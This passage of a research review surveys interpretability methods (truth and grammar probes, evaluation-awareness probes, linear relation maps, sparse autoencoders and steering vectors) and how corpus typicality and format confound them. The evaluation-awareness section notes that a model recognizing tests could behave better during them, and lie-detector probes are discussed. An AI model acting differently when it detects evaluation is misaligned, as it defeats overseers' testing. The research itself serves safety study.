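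*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* makes false answers more likely by including in the prompt questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards those answers. In a second test, truth conflicts with a persona's private beliefs, and in a third, it conflicts with compliance with instructions. For example, the model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the options are "(13)" and "[11]". Each of the eight older probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three.

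A prompt can make a false answer likely without making it any more common in the pretraining data. This test therefore separates truth from likelihood in context, but a probe could pass it while still confusing truth with typicality. The "likely" dataset has a similar limitation, since it varies only how expected the last token is. A probe that responded to rare topics or odd spelling might not look like a probability detector on that dataset.

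### Grammatical but improbable sentences

Probes for grammar face the same confounder, because ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable than grammatical ones. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested for it by reversing the relationship between grammaticality and probability in the training data. The paper studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using a probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

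For each test dataset, Li and Kim trained probes on sentences from the other datasets, selected in three ways. The baseline placed no restriction on probability. The "Favour" condition used the most probable 20% of grammatical sentences and the least probable 20% of ungrammatical ones, which strengthened the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. The "Counter" condition used the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule from the Counter sentences and do badly on ordinary test sentences.

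The average change in accuracy from the baseline ranged across models from −3.19 to +6.12 percentage points under Counter, and from −2.61 to +1.53 under Favour. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that beat a shuffled-label control in the baseline also beat it under Counter. The claim that these models represent grammaticality therefore still holds after a direct test of whether probability explains the probes' accuracy.

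Successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English sentences in five of the stronger models, so a loss of 3 points would be about a fifth of their margin over guessing. These five models include OLMo-2 7B, which had the largest loss. Probability may therefore contribute a little to the probes' accuracy in some models. The result also depends on how Li and Kim ranked the sentences. If they used total probability rather than probability per token, the improbable sentences were also mostly longer, and the reversal was partly a reversal of length.

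Implausible meanings had a small effect too. One of the benchmarks, SCaMP, has a version in which every sentence, grammatical or not, pairs a verb with something it can't sensibly apply to. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost 1.06 points on average when tested on these implausible ones. Li and Kim also removed from each probe's direction the part it shared with probes for properties such as truth and plausibility, and accuracy barely changed. When they instead removed the part shared with other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the procedure can remove a signal when one is present.

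In a companion study, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare probe scores directly with probability. They trained probes on 50,000 sentences from news and books, and on damaged copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. This training set doesn't separate grammar from probability, since inserting random words makes a sentence less probable as well as ungrammatical. The evidence therefore comes from how the probes behaved on other data.

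The probes separated acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones better than the models' log-probabilities did on three English acceptability benchmarks, but log-probability did better on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility. A probe that only copied log-probability could not produce both results. The rank correlation between probe score and log-probability was also modest, ranging from 0.09 to 0.47 across six models and three benchmarks.

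A linear regression on the last token's activations explained 51% to 68% of the variance in log-probability per token, depending on the model, so a probe could have used probability if the training data had favoured it enough. Giving the probes log-probability as an extra input produced no consistent improvement, probably because the activations already contained any useful part of it. All six models were base models, because Wang and colleagues expected instruction tuning to distort the probabilities.

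### Evaluation awareness and the form of the prompt

Several research groups have used probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognizes tests could behave better during them. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user requests, which differ in many ways besides purpose.

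In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format using probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained a standard probe to distinguish 1,076 benchmark questions from 1,076 user requests, after matching the two sets for length (their medians were originally 248 and 113 characters). Devbunova then tested the probe on user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and on the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. A second probe, called "paired", trained on all four kinds of prompt.

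| Prompts | Called "evaluation" by the standard probe | Called "evaluation" by the paired probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe looks almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained to separate, but its accuracy is 51% when all four kinds of prompt are weighted equally. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to templates such as multiple choice rather than to formal language in general.

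The paired probe may have succeeded by learning to recognize MuTual. All the informal "evaluation" prompts came from that dataset and were shorter than the rest, and the opening line of a dialogue hardly looks like a test. Devbunova interprets the probe's success differently, as a sign that a probe can learn purpose once the training data separates purpose from format. A fair check would use informal test questions from a source that was absent from training.

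Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks identical and varied the wording around them. He combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs of framings. For each pair he computed a direction from the difference in average activations, and scored it on 400 other prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The score, which is standard in this line of work, is

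max over layers of | AUC − 0.5 |.

Wording affected the scores more than the choice of model did. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on which pair of framings was used, and it was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Two directions computed from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged 0.37. Four models are few for estimating variances. The exact figures did not carry over to two other model families, but wording could reverse the trend with size in those families too.

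A separate problem with the 400 scoring prompts is that the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier given only the words that occurred in each prompt separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. Words such as "choices" indicated testing, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Unlike the probes, this classifier was trained on labels from the scoring set, so Noël doesn't claim that it beats them. But the result shows that a direction could score well by responding to vocabulary or format.

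To find out how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël used the data behind scores published by another researcher, Manek. Manek's direction is the average difference between the activations aᵢ and bᵢ for two versions of each of 204 questions. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1.

The reversals remove any consistent connection with evaluation but leave the rest of the method unchanged. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while these directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

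Part of the reason is that the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign, so even a random direction scores above chance. The large differences in form between the two sets of prompts probably raise the scores further. The same control is a useful baseline for any study that reports the best of many layers. Noël concludes that these scores are poor evidence that models are aware of evaluation, not that models are unaware of it. Not every published result disappears. In a study of 15 models by Chaudhary and colleagues, the correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after Noël corrected for choosing the best layer, though he couldn't apply the stronger control with reversed signs to that study.

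Surface wording is a strong baseline in other safety applications too. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues found that simple n-gram classifiers can come close to probes at recognizing harmful requests from familiar datasets.

### Recall and truth

A probe may also detect whether a model is recalling something it learned about a subject. Such recall is more closely related to typicality than prompt format is. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect this recall. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences and divided the wrong answers into two groups.

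An associated error draws on a strong link between the subject and the answer. Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together, for example, so a model might give Chicago as his birthplace. An unassociated error is closer to a guess, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model has no information about. Cheang and colleagues distinguished the two by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

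They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, and compared them with two simple signals that need no probe. The popularity of a subject is its average number of monthly Wikipedia page views, a stand-in for how often it appeared in training. The AUCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Correct answers against associated errors | Correct answers against unassociated errors |
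| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Popularity performs almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors, although it uses no information from the model's activations. A probe with an AUC of 0.91 might therefore add little to knowing how famous the subject is. On associated errors, popularity and probability are useless, and the probes are only moderately better than chance. Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for this comparison, so a mismatch between training and test errors can't explain the low scores.

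Scores on the overall mix of answers would hide this weakness. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. A probe that detected recall perfectly, but nothing else related to truth, would accept the first two groups and reject the third, with an accuracy of 89% and an AUC of 0.92. Its AUC for separating correct answers from associated errors would be 0.5. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately, which makes this difference visible.

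Stratifying by popularity would help less than one might expect, because the associated errors are concentrated among famous subjects, alongside most of the correct answers. Among the least popular subjects, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. A recall detector would still do fairly well on the most popular subjects because it could reject the unassociated errors, but about a fifth of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

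This study is somewhat circular, because Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their reliance on attention to the subject, which correct answers also tend to have. They acknowledge this and offer other evidence. Disrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse instead of giving wrong answers. When trained on unassociated errors, it refused in 82% of new cases, compared with only 33% when trained and tested on associated errors.

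These results are about whether an answer is correct, not whether the model believes it. If a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a perfect probe for its beliefs should label that statement true. Marks and Tegmark avoided the issue by using simple facts that their models almost certainly knew. The two studies are compatible because a model might represent the truth of facts it knows but have no internal sign that its confident mistakes are wrong. To separate recall from belief, researchers could use false statements about famous subjects where the false answer is strongly associated with the subject but the model reliably answers correctly when asked.

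Popularity may also affect which signals are available to a probe. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes signals that rely on information flowing from the question to the answer from signals that rely on patterns in the generated answer. The first kind was more common for popular subjects and the second for obscure ones. A probe trained mostly on famous people might therefore learn a signal that is weak or absent for obscure people, which would make popularity an effect modifier as well as a confounder.

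### Format, style and length

Several of these studies are good evidence that probes can learn the wrong property, but not all of them show that this property is typicality.

| Study | What the researchers varied or compared | Measure related to typicality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and Tegmark | Likely and unlikely endings; negation | Log-probability |
| Li and Kim | Probability of the training sentences | Sentence probability |
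| Wang and colleagues, on grammar | Probe scores and probability | Log-probability per token |
| Cheang and colleagues | Correct answers and two kinds of error | Wikipedia page views |
| Devbunova | Purpose, format and tone | None |
| Noël | Wording around identical tasks | None |

Multiple-choice questions have a distinctive format, but they are common on the web, so they may be as typical of pretraining text as chat messages are. The standard probe in Devbunova's experiment could make the same mistakes even if every prompt had the same perplexity. Conversely, two sets of multiple-choice questions can have the same layout while one asks about famous people and the other about obscure ones, and matching the format would not remove that difference.

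Length is correlated with typicality, because short texts tend to have higher perplexity. Matching two sets of texts for length removes this source of difference but leaves differences in vocabulary and subject. Style is correlated with typicality too, since an unusual style is usually harder to predict. Manek looked for signs that models had memorized the prompts Noël later used for scoring by comparing perplexities on them. As Noël points out, this compared multiple-choice questions with free-form requests, so it can't separate familiarity from format.

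A researcher can check for both kinds of confounding by first trying to predict the labels without activations. One simple classifier could use word counts and length, and another could use only perplexity and corpus counts. If the second has an AUC close to the probe's, typicality is a serious candidate explanation, though the probe may still be using something else. The researcher can then use Li and Kim's design to settle the question more directly. Nobody seems to have done this for evaluation awareness, which would require training the probe on improbable test prompts and probable user requests in the same format, then testing it on probable test prompts and improbable user requests.

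## Training frequency and the features a model represents

Models recall facts about famous subjects more reliably than facts about obscure ones, so a probe for truth may be detecting fame. How often a fact occurs in pretraining may also affect how a model represents it, and therefore whether a simple method can find it. The best evidence comes from relations, such as that between a country and its capital.

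### One linear map per relation

When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers add information about Davis to the activations at his name, and later layers use that information to predict "trumpet". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one linear map per relation could replace those later layers.

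Let s be the activation vector at the last token of the subject in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. F is non-linear, but close to any particular subject s₀ it is approximately

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of F's derivatives at s₀. Multiplying this out gives Ws + b, with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight subjects to get a linear relational embedding (LRE). If F is nearly linear across all musicians, the eight Jacobians are similar and their average works for other musicians too. If F is not, the Jacobians differ and the average may suit none of them. They also multiplied W by a constant greater than 1, because the raw map underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another.

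They scored each LRE in two ways. Faithfulness, which has a different meaning here than it does for circuits, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. Causality tests whether the map can be used to control the model. To change an output o into another output o′, they edit the subject's activations by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o),

using an approximate inverse of W. Causality is the share of edits that work, for example by making the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

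Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, and almost half had a faithfulness above 60%. Others, such as the relation between companies and their CEOs, scored much lower, even though the tests included only facts that the model got right.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested what each term in these maps does, using OLMo 3 7B and 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The LRE for capitals gave the correct answer for 12 countries. When they replaced its Ws term with the one from the LRE for largest cities, it was still correct for 12, but with b alone it was correct for none. The constant b therefore seems to specify the relation, while Ws supplies information about the country that is useful for more than one relation.

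### Co-occurrence and linear structure

Merullo and colleagues fitted LREs for 24 of these relations and counted how often the subjects and objects occurred together in training. They preferred causality to faithfulness as a measure, because an LRE can easily match a model that gives the same answer for nearly every subject. Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59).

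Merullo and colleagues treat a causality above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity. Relations reached this threshold, on average, when their subject-object pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. The results for the two OLMo models suggest that larger models need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this.

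The thresholds held at all eight points checked during training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. A relation that reaches 1,000 co-occurrences within the first 41 billion tokens is about 50 times as common in the text as one that takes 2 trillion. Both tend to have a good linear map once they reach 1,000 co-occurrences, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than how much other training the model has had.

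The counts are averages over a relation, so they don't show how often a single fact must occur. If nine pairs occur 10 times each and a tenth occurs 10,000 times, the average is just over 1,000. The correlations are also imprecise. If the 24 relations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.62 to 0.92, which includes the correlation for subject frequency. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require pretraining models on altered data. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42, possibly because a text can explain what a historian is without using the dataset's phrase "researching history".

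Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link with frequency in OLMo 3 7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with object frequency and 0.14 with subject frequency. But because they used faithfulness, their results are hard to compare with those of Merullo and colleagues. Their data include the relation between landmarks and continents, which Merullo and colleagues dropped because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. If the model usually answers "Antarctica", a map that always gives that answer will look faithful however rare the landmarks are.

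Rohweder and colleagues found that a score that uses no information about the relation predicted faithfulness better. They computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", averaged them over subjects of the same type, and applied the result to each subject's activations. They then checked how highly the output ranked the model's answer to the real question, such as a country's capital. This ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. They conclude that a relation has a good linear map when its answers are already prominent in its subjects' representations.

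This explanation is compatible with an effect of frequency. If "France" and "Paris" appear together often in the training data, Paris probably becomes more prominent in the model's representation of France. Prominence would then mediate the effect of frequency.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) measured linearity without the Jacobian approximation. They found that linearity varied with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. A threshold measured with one prompt per relation may therefore not hold for other prompts.

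### Accurate answers without a linear map

OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star with 84% accuracy when given five examples, but the LRE's causality was only 44%. These stars and constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. The relation between products and companies, which was also infrequent, showed a similar gap. Gaps this large were unusual, since accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points on average in the final model.

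The obvious interpretation is that the model recalls rare facts non-linearly. If so, a linear method can fail on rare facts that the model knows, and researchers who test only linear methods will underestimate what models know about obscure subjects.

Star names allow other explanations because many catalogue names include an abbreviation of the constellation, as in "rho01 Cnc", a star in Cancer. A model could name the constellation by expanding the abbreviation, without having learned anything about the star. There is no reason to expect a single linear map to cover both expanding an abbreviation and recalling that Arcturus is in Boötes.

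The model may also fail to identify the subject. When Rohweder and colleagues decoded the activations for "rho01 Cnc" with their neutral prompt, the top results included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also a way of controlling machine tools. For the actor Barry Sobel, the results included "Jewish" and "Israel", which they attribute to a rabbi, Henry Sobel. Obscure people are more likely to share a surname with someone better known, so this error should be more common for atypical subjects. To isolate non-linear recall, a researcher could use only stars whose names don't reveal the constellation and first check that the model identifies each one correctly.

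Scoring only the first token of an answer causes a different problem. Rohweder and colleagues asked the model which university each of 91 people attended, and it answered "University" for 54 of them. An LRE that outputs "University" counts as correct for all 54, even if it contains no information about where any of them studied.

### Answer probabilities and the frequency of facts

Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict frequencies from the model. They trained a regression on most of the relations and tested it on the rest. Its inputs were at first only the log-probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy. Adding the faithfulness and causality measures raised the share of object frequencies predicted to within a factor of ten by about 30 percentage points, to roughly 70%, and reduced the typical error from a factor of about 67 to about 8.

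Log-probability is a poor proxy for how often a fact appears in training. Suppose a corpus names the capital of France a million times and the capital of Bhutan a thousand times, and the name given is correct 95% of the time in both cases. A model that fits the corpus perfectly will give "Paris" and "Thimphu" the same probability, 0.95, despite the thousandfold difference in frequency.

The perplexity of a whole statement is slightly more informative, because it includes the surprisal of the subject. If "Bhutan" is a thousand times less probable than "France" at the start of a ten-token statement, using "Bhutan" instead adds about 6.9 nats to the total surprisal and doubles the perplexity. A single typo can raise perplexity just as much. Perplexity can be a reasonable measure of how familiar the wording is, as Haller and colleagues' comparison with 6-gram counts suggests, but it is a poor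 substitute for counting how often particular facts appear in the training data.

Measures of linear structure are not a good substitute either. They predicted how often an object occurred, but for subject-object pairs they were barely better than guessing the average. A regression that used these measures and was fitted to OLMo predicted 65% of object frequencies for GPT-J to within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for one that used log-probabilities. When the regressions were fitted to GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%, and guessing the average also scored 41%. Individual predictions can be very unreliable. The regression estimated that "Princess Diana" occurred 5,826 times based on the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 times based on the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother. The true count was 27,094. For a model with unpublished training data,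 the method can give a rough idea of how common a name was, but not how well the training data covered a fact.

### Features for rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on both the model's pretraining data and a second large collection of text, which researchers run through the finished model to produce the activations the SAE is trained on. Training reduces the SAE's average reconstruction error using a limited number of features. A feature that helps on one token in a thousand lowers the average error a thousand times as much as one that helps equally on one token in a million, so common concepts tend to get features first.

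In 2024, Anthropic looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each category contained 100 to 200 concepts. Concepts that occurred often in the text nearly always had a feature, and larger SAEs covered rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million features in use, that is roughly one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion features in use to have a 50% chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

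A model can know about a concept even when an SAE trained on it has no feature for that concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. An SAE can also represent a concept by combining several broader features. A researcher who finds no feature for an obscure concept should therefore try a probe before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

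The Anthropic result can't show which corpus was responsible, because the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's pretraining text. To separate the two corpora's effects, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the SAEs' training text.

### Dictionaries from web text and chat data

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model. One was trained on web and other text from the Pile, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers also put the Pile text into Qwen's chat format, so the results can't be explained by only one corpus having chat markers.

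They then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. One feature from the chat SAE approximated this direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE did. The Pile SAE's most similar feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. The researchers suggest that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so a feature for them would add little to a small dictionary.

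This was hard to detect from standard measures of quality. On chat data, the chat SAE captured 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile SAE captured 75%. A researcher who looked only at those figures might consider the Pile SAE good enough for studying refusals.

The researchers also trained SAEs on activations from the base version of the model. A base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. Distance from the pretraining distribution can't explain this result, because it was the same for all of these SAEs. The relevant reference distribution is the text used to train the SAE. An input can be typical of a model's pretraining data and still be out-of-distribution for an SAE used to study that model.

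The experiment used only one SAE per dataset and model, a serious limitation because SAEs vary greatly even when trained on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Random variation probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 1 feature and more than 32, but training several SAEs on each dataset would settle whether it does.

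The amount of data also affects which features appear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small-data SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the large-data SAE, but only 2% of features had a strict match in the larger run. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another researcher would find the same features.

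Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting activations from the same stream of web text. One was random selection, which preserved the usual mix of common and rare activations. The other repeatedly added the activation farthest from those already selected, which favours unusual ones. Random selection generally gave better reconstruction, but the more diverse selection produced features with better explanation scores in 79% of comparisons. Training a dictionary on more unusual inputs can therefore improve some of its properties and harm others.

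### A neuron with several apparent meanings

The texts that researchers read when they name a feature come from yet another dataset. Before SAEs were in use, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that relying on a single dataset can be misleading. They studied individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, and in novels they described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

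Across four datasets, the neurons that annotators examined had 2.5 distinct apparent meanings on average, so neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in activation space, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a special role.

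Part of the reason is that sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, where nearby sentences have similar content. The most extreme sentences in a dataset along any direction will often come from the same neighbourhood and share a theme. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations. Atypical sentences can thus strongly influence how researchers label neurons. They don't explain the whole effect, though, because it persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

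Distance from pretraining text also doesn't explain why neuron 221 in BERT appeared to have different meanings on different datasets. BERT's developers pretrained it on Wikipedia and a collection of novels, and the neuron's apparent meaning differed even between text from those two sources. Testing only on typical inputs would therefore not have prevented the mistake of inferring the neuron's meaning from a single dataset.

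Some directions had consistent associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Features found with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still need to be tested outside the domain where they were found. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested SAE features that seemed to indicate whether a question was answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to new domains.

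### Explanation scores on different corpora

Modern dictionaries have too many features to label by hand, so researchers ask one language model to describe each feature and another to score how well the description predicts the feature's activity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these scores depend on the evaluation text. It used SAEs for Pythia-160M and the multilingual model Apertus-8B, with texts from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code.

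Average scores changed fairly little. For Pythia, the mean AUC for picking out texts that activate a feature ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. The scores of individual features were much less stable. The table shows the reliability of four kinds of score. A reliability of 1 means that differences between features stay the same across conditions, and values below 0.5 are poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero.

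| What the score measures | Pythia, new corpus | Pythia, new examples | Apertus, new corpus | Apertus, new examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting activation token by token | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Picking out texts that activate the feature | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Judging whether marked tokens fit the explanation | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Whether strong activations are limited to the concept | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.08 |

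Testing on new examples, meaning another random sample from the same corpus, reduced reliability more than changing the corpus did in five of the eight comparisons. Sampling noise could therefore account for much of the apparent effect of the corpus. Results from the Pile and C4 support this interpretation. Both consist largely of general web text, but the ten features with the best token-by-token scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than they would have by chance.

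Some differences in explanation scores between corpora are probably real. A feature for a programming construct should score higher on GitHub code than on Wikipedia, and van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement can reflect such specialization. To distinguish specialization from noise, a researcher can score each feature on several samples from every corpus and check whether its scores differ more between corpora than within them.

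The choice of corpus also determines which features receive a score. Of the Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled, 258 were active at least once in the Pile texts but only 215 in the Wikipedia texts. Limiting a comparison to features active in every corpus would leave out the most specialized ones, so researchers should report how many features they excluded and which corpora those features were active in.

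## Steering vectors on typical and untypical inputs

Steering changes a model's activations, so it can show whether a direction inside the model affects the model's behavior. The effect varies widely across inputs. Low typicality could be one reason, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### How researchers make and test a steering vector

The most studied method, contrastive activation addition, starts with questions that each have two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. If the behaviour is honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The researcher appends each answer to the question, runs the model on both versions and records the activations at the answer token in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference,

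v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)],

where a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) is the activation vector for question xᵢ with the answer that shows the behaviour, and a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) is the one for the other answer. To steer the model, the researcher adds λv to the activations in the same layer on new questions. The number λ sets the strength.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measure the effect on a single input x with the logit difference,

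m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻).

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, so m(x) is the log odds of the target answer against the other one. The effect of steering is the change in m(x). An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 2.7. If steering lowers m(x), the input is called anti-steerable.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) uses seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fits a line through the resulting values of m, and calls the slope steerability.

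### Three distances

Besides the input's distance from pretraining text, steering involves two other distances that are easy to confuse with it.

| Distance | How to measure it | A case where it can be large while the others are small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input text from pretraining text | Perplexity or corpus counts of the prompt | A misspelled question to an unsteered model |
| Altered activations from normal activations | Size of the change compared with natural changes | A long vector in a direction that later layers mostly ignore |
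| Output text from fluent text | Perplexity of the response under the unsteered model | An unsteered model that picks its words too randomly |

Effective steering can move activations much farther than a change in the prompt does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and then shuffled the answers among the examples. The natural change is the difference between the last-token activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The steering vectors that restored the task were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. The vectors had very little effect when Shih and colleagues shrank them to the size of the natural change.

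These ratios come from one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it. The two prompts also contain the same words and end with the same query, so the natural change between them may be unusually small. Even so, a vector this long could hide any difference between a typical question and a garbled one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which steering is so strong that the model's logits no longer depend on the prompt. An experiment at that strength would find no effect of typicality, even if there is one at ordinary strengths.

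*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost surely don't match those of any real prompt. The set of possible prompts is countable, while activations can take a continuous range of values, so a shifted activation almost never exactly equals one that a real prompt produces. But this is true of even a tiny shift, so the theorem doesn't show that steered activations are far from normal ones.

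Two different measures of output text are called perplexity, and neither measures how typical the input is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how improbable the steered response is under the unsteered model, which is a reasonable test of fluency. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, measure how improbable the unsteered model's response becomes under the steered model. They found that this response became less probable for almost all topics, even at low steering strength. That could happen because the steered model writes badly, or because it writes fluently but gives a different answer, as steering is meant to make it do.

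### Variation between inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to report how much steering varies between inputs. They tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, mostly using model-written questions about personality and behaviour. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved the model away from the target behaviour. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better for some behaviours when the target answer was "(A)" and for others when it was "(B)", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the data used to make the vectors.

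They also applied the vectors to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, which they call out-of-distribution relative to the original prompts. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). The added instructions were plain English, so the result does not show how distance from pretraining text affects steering.

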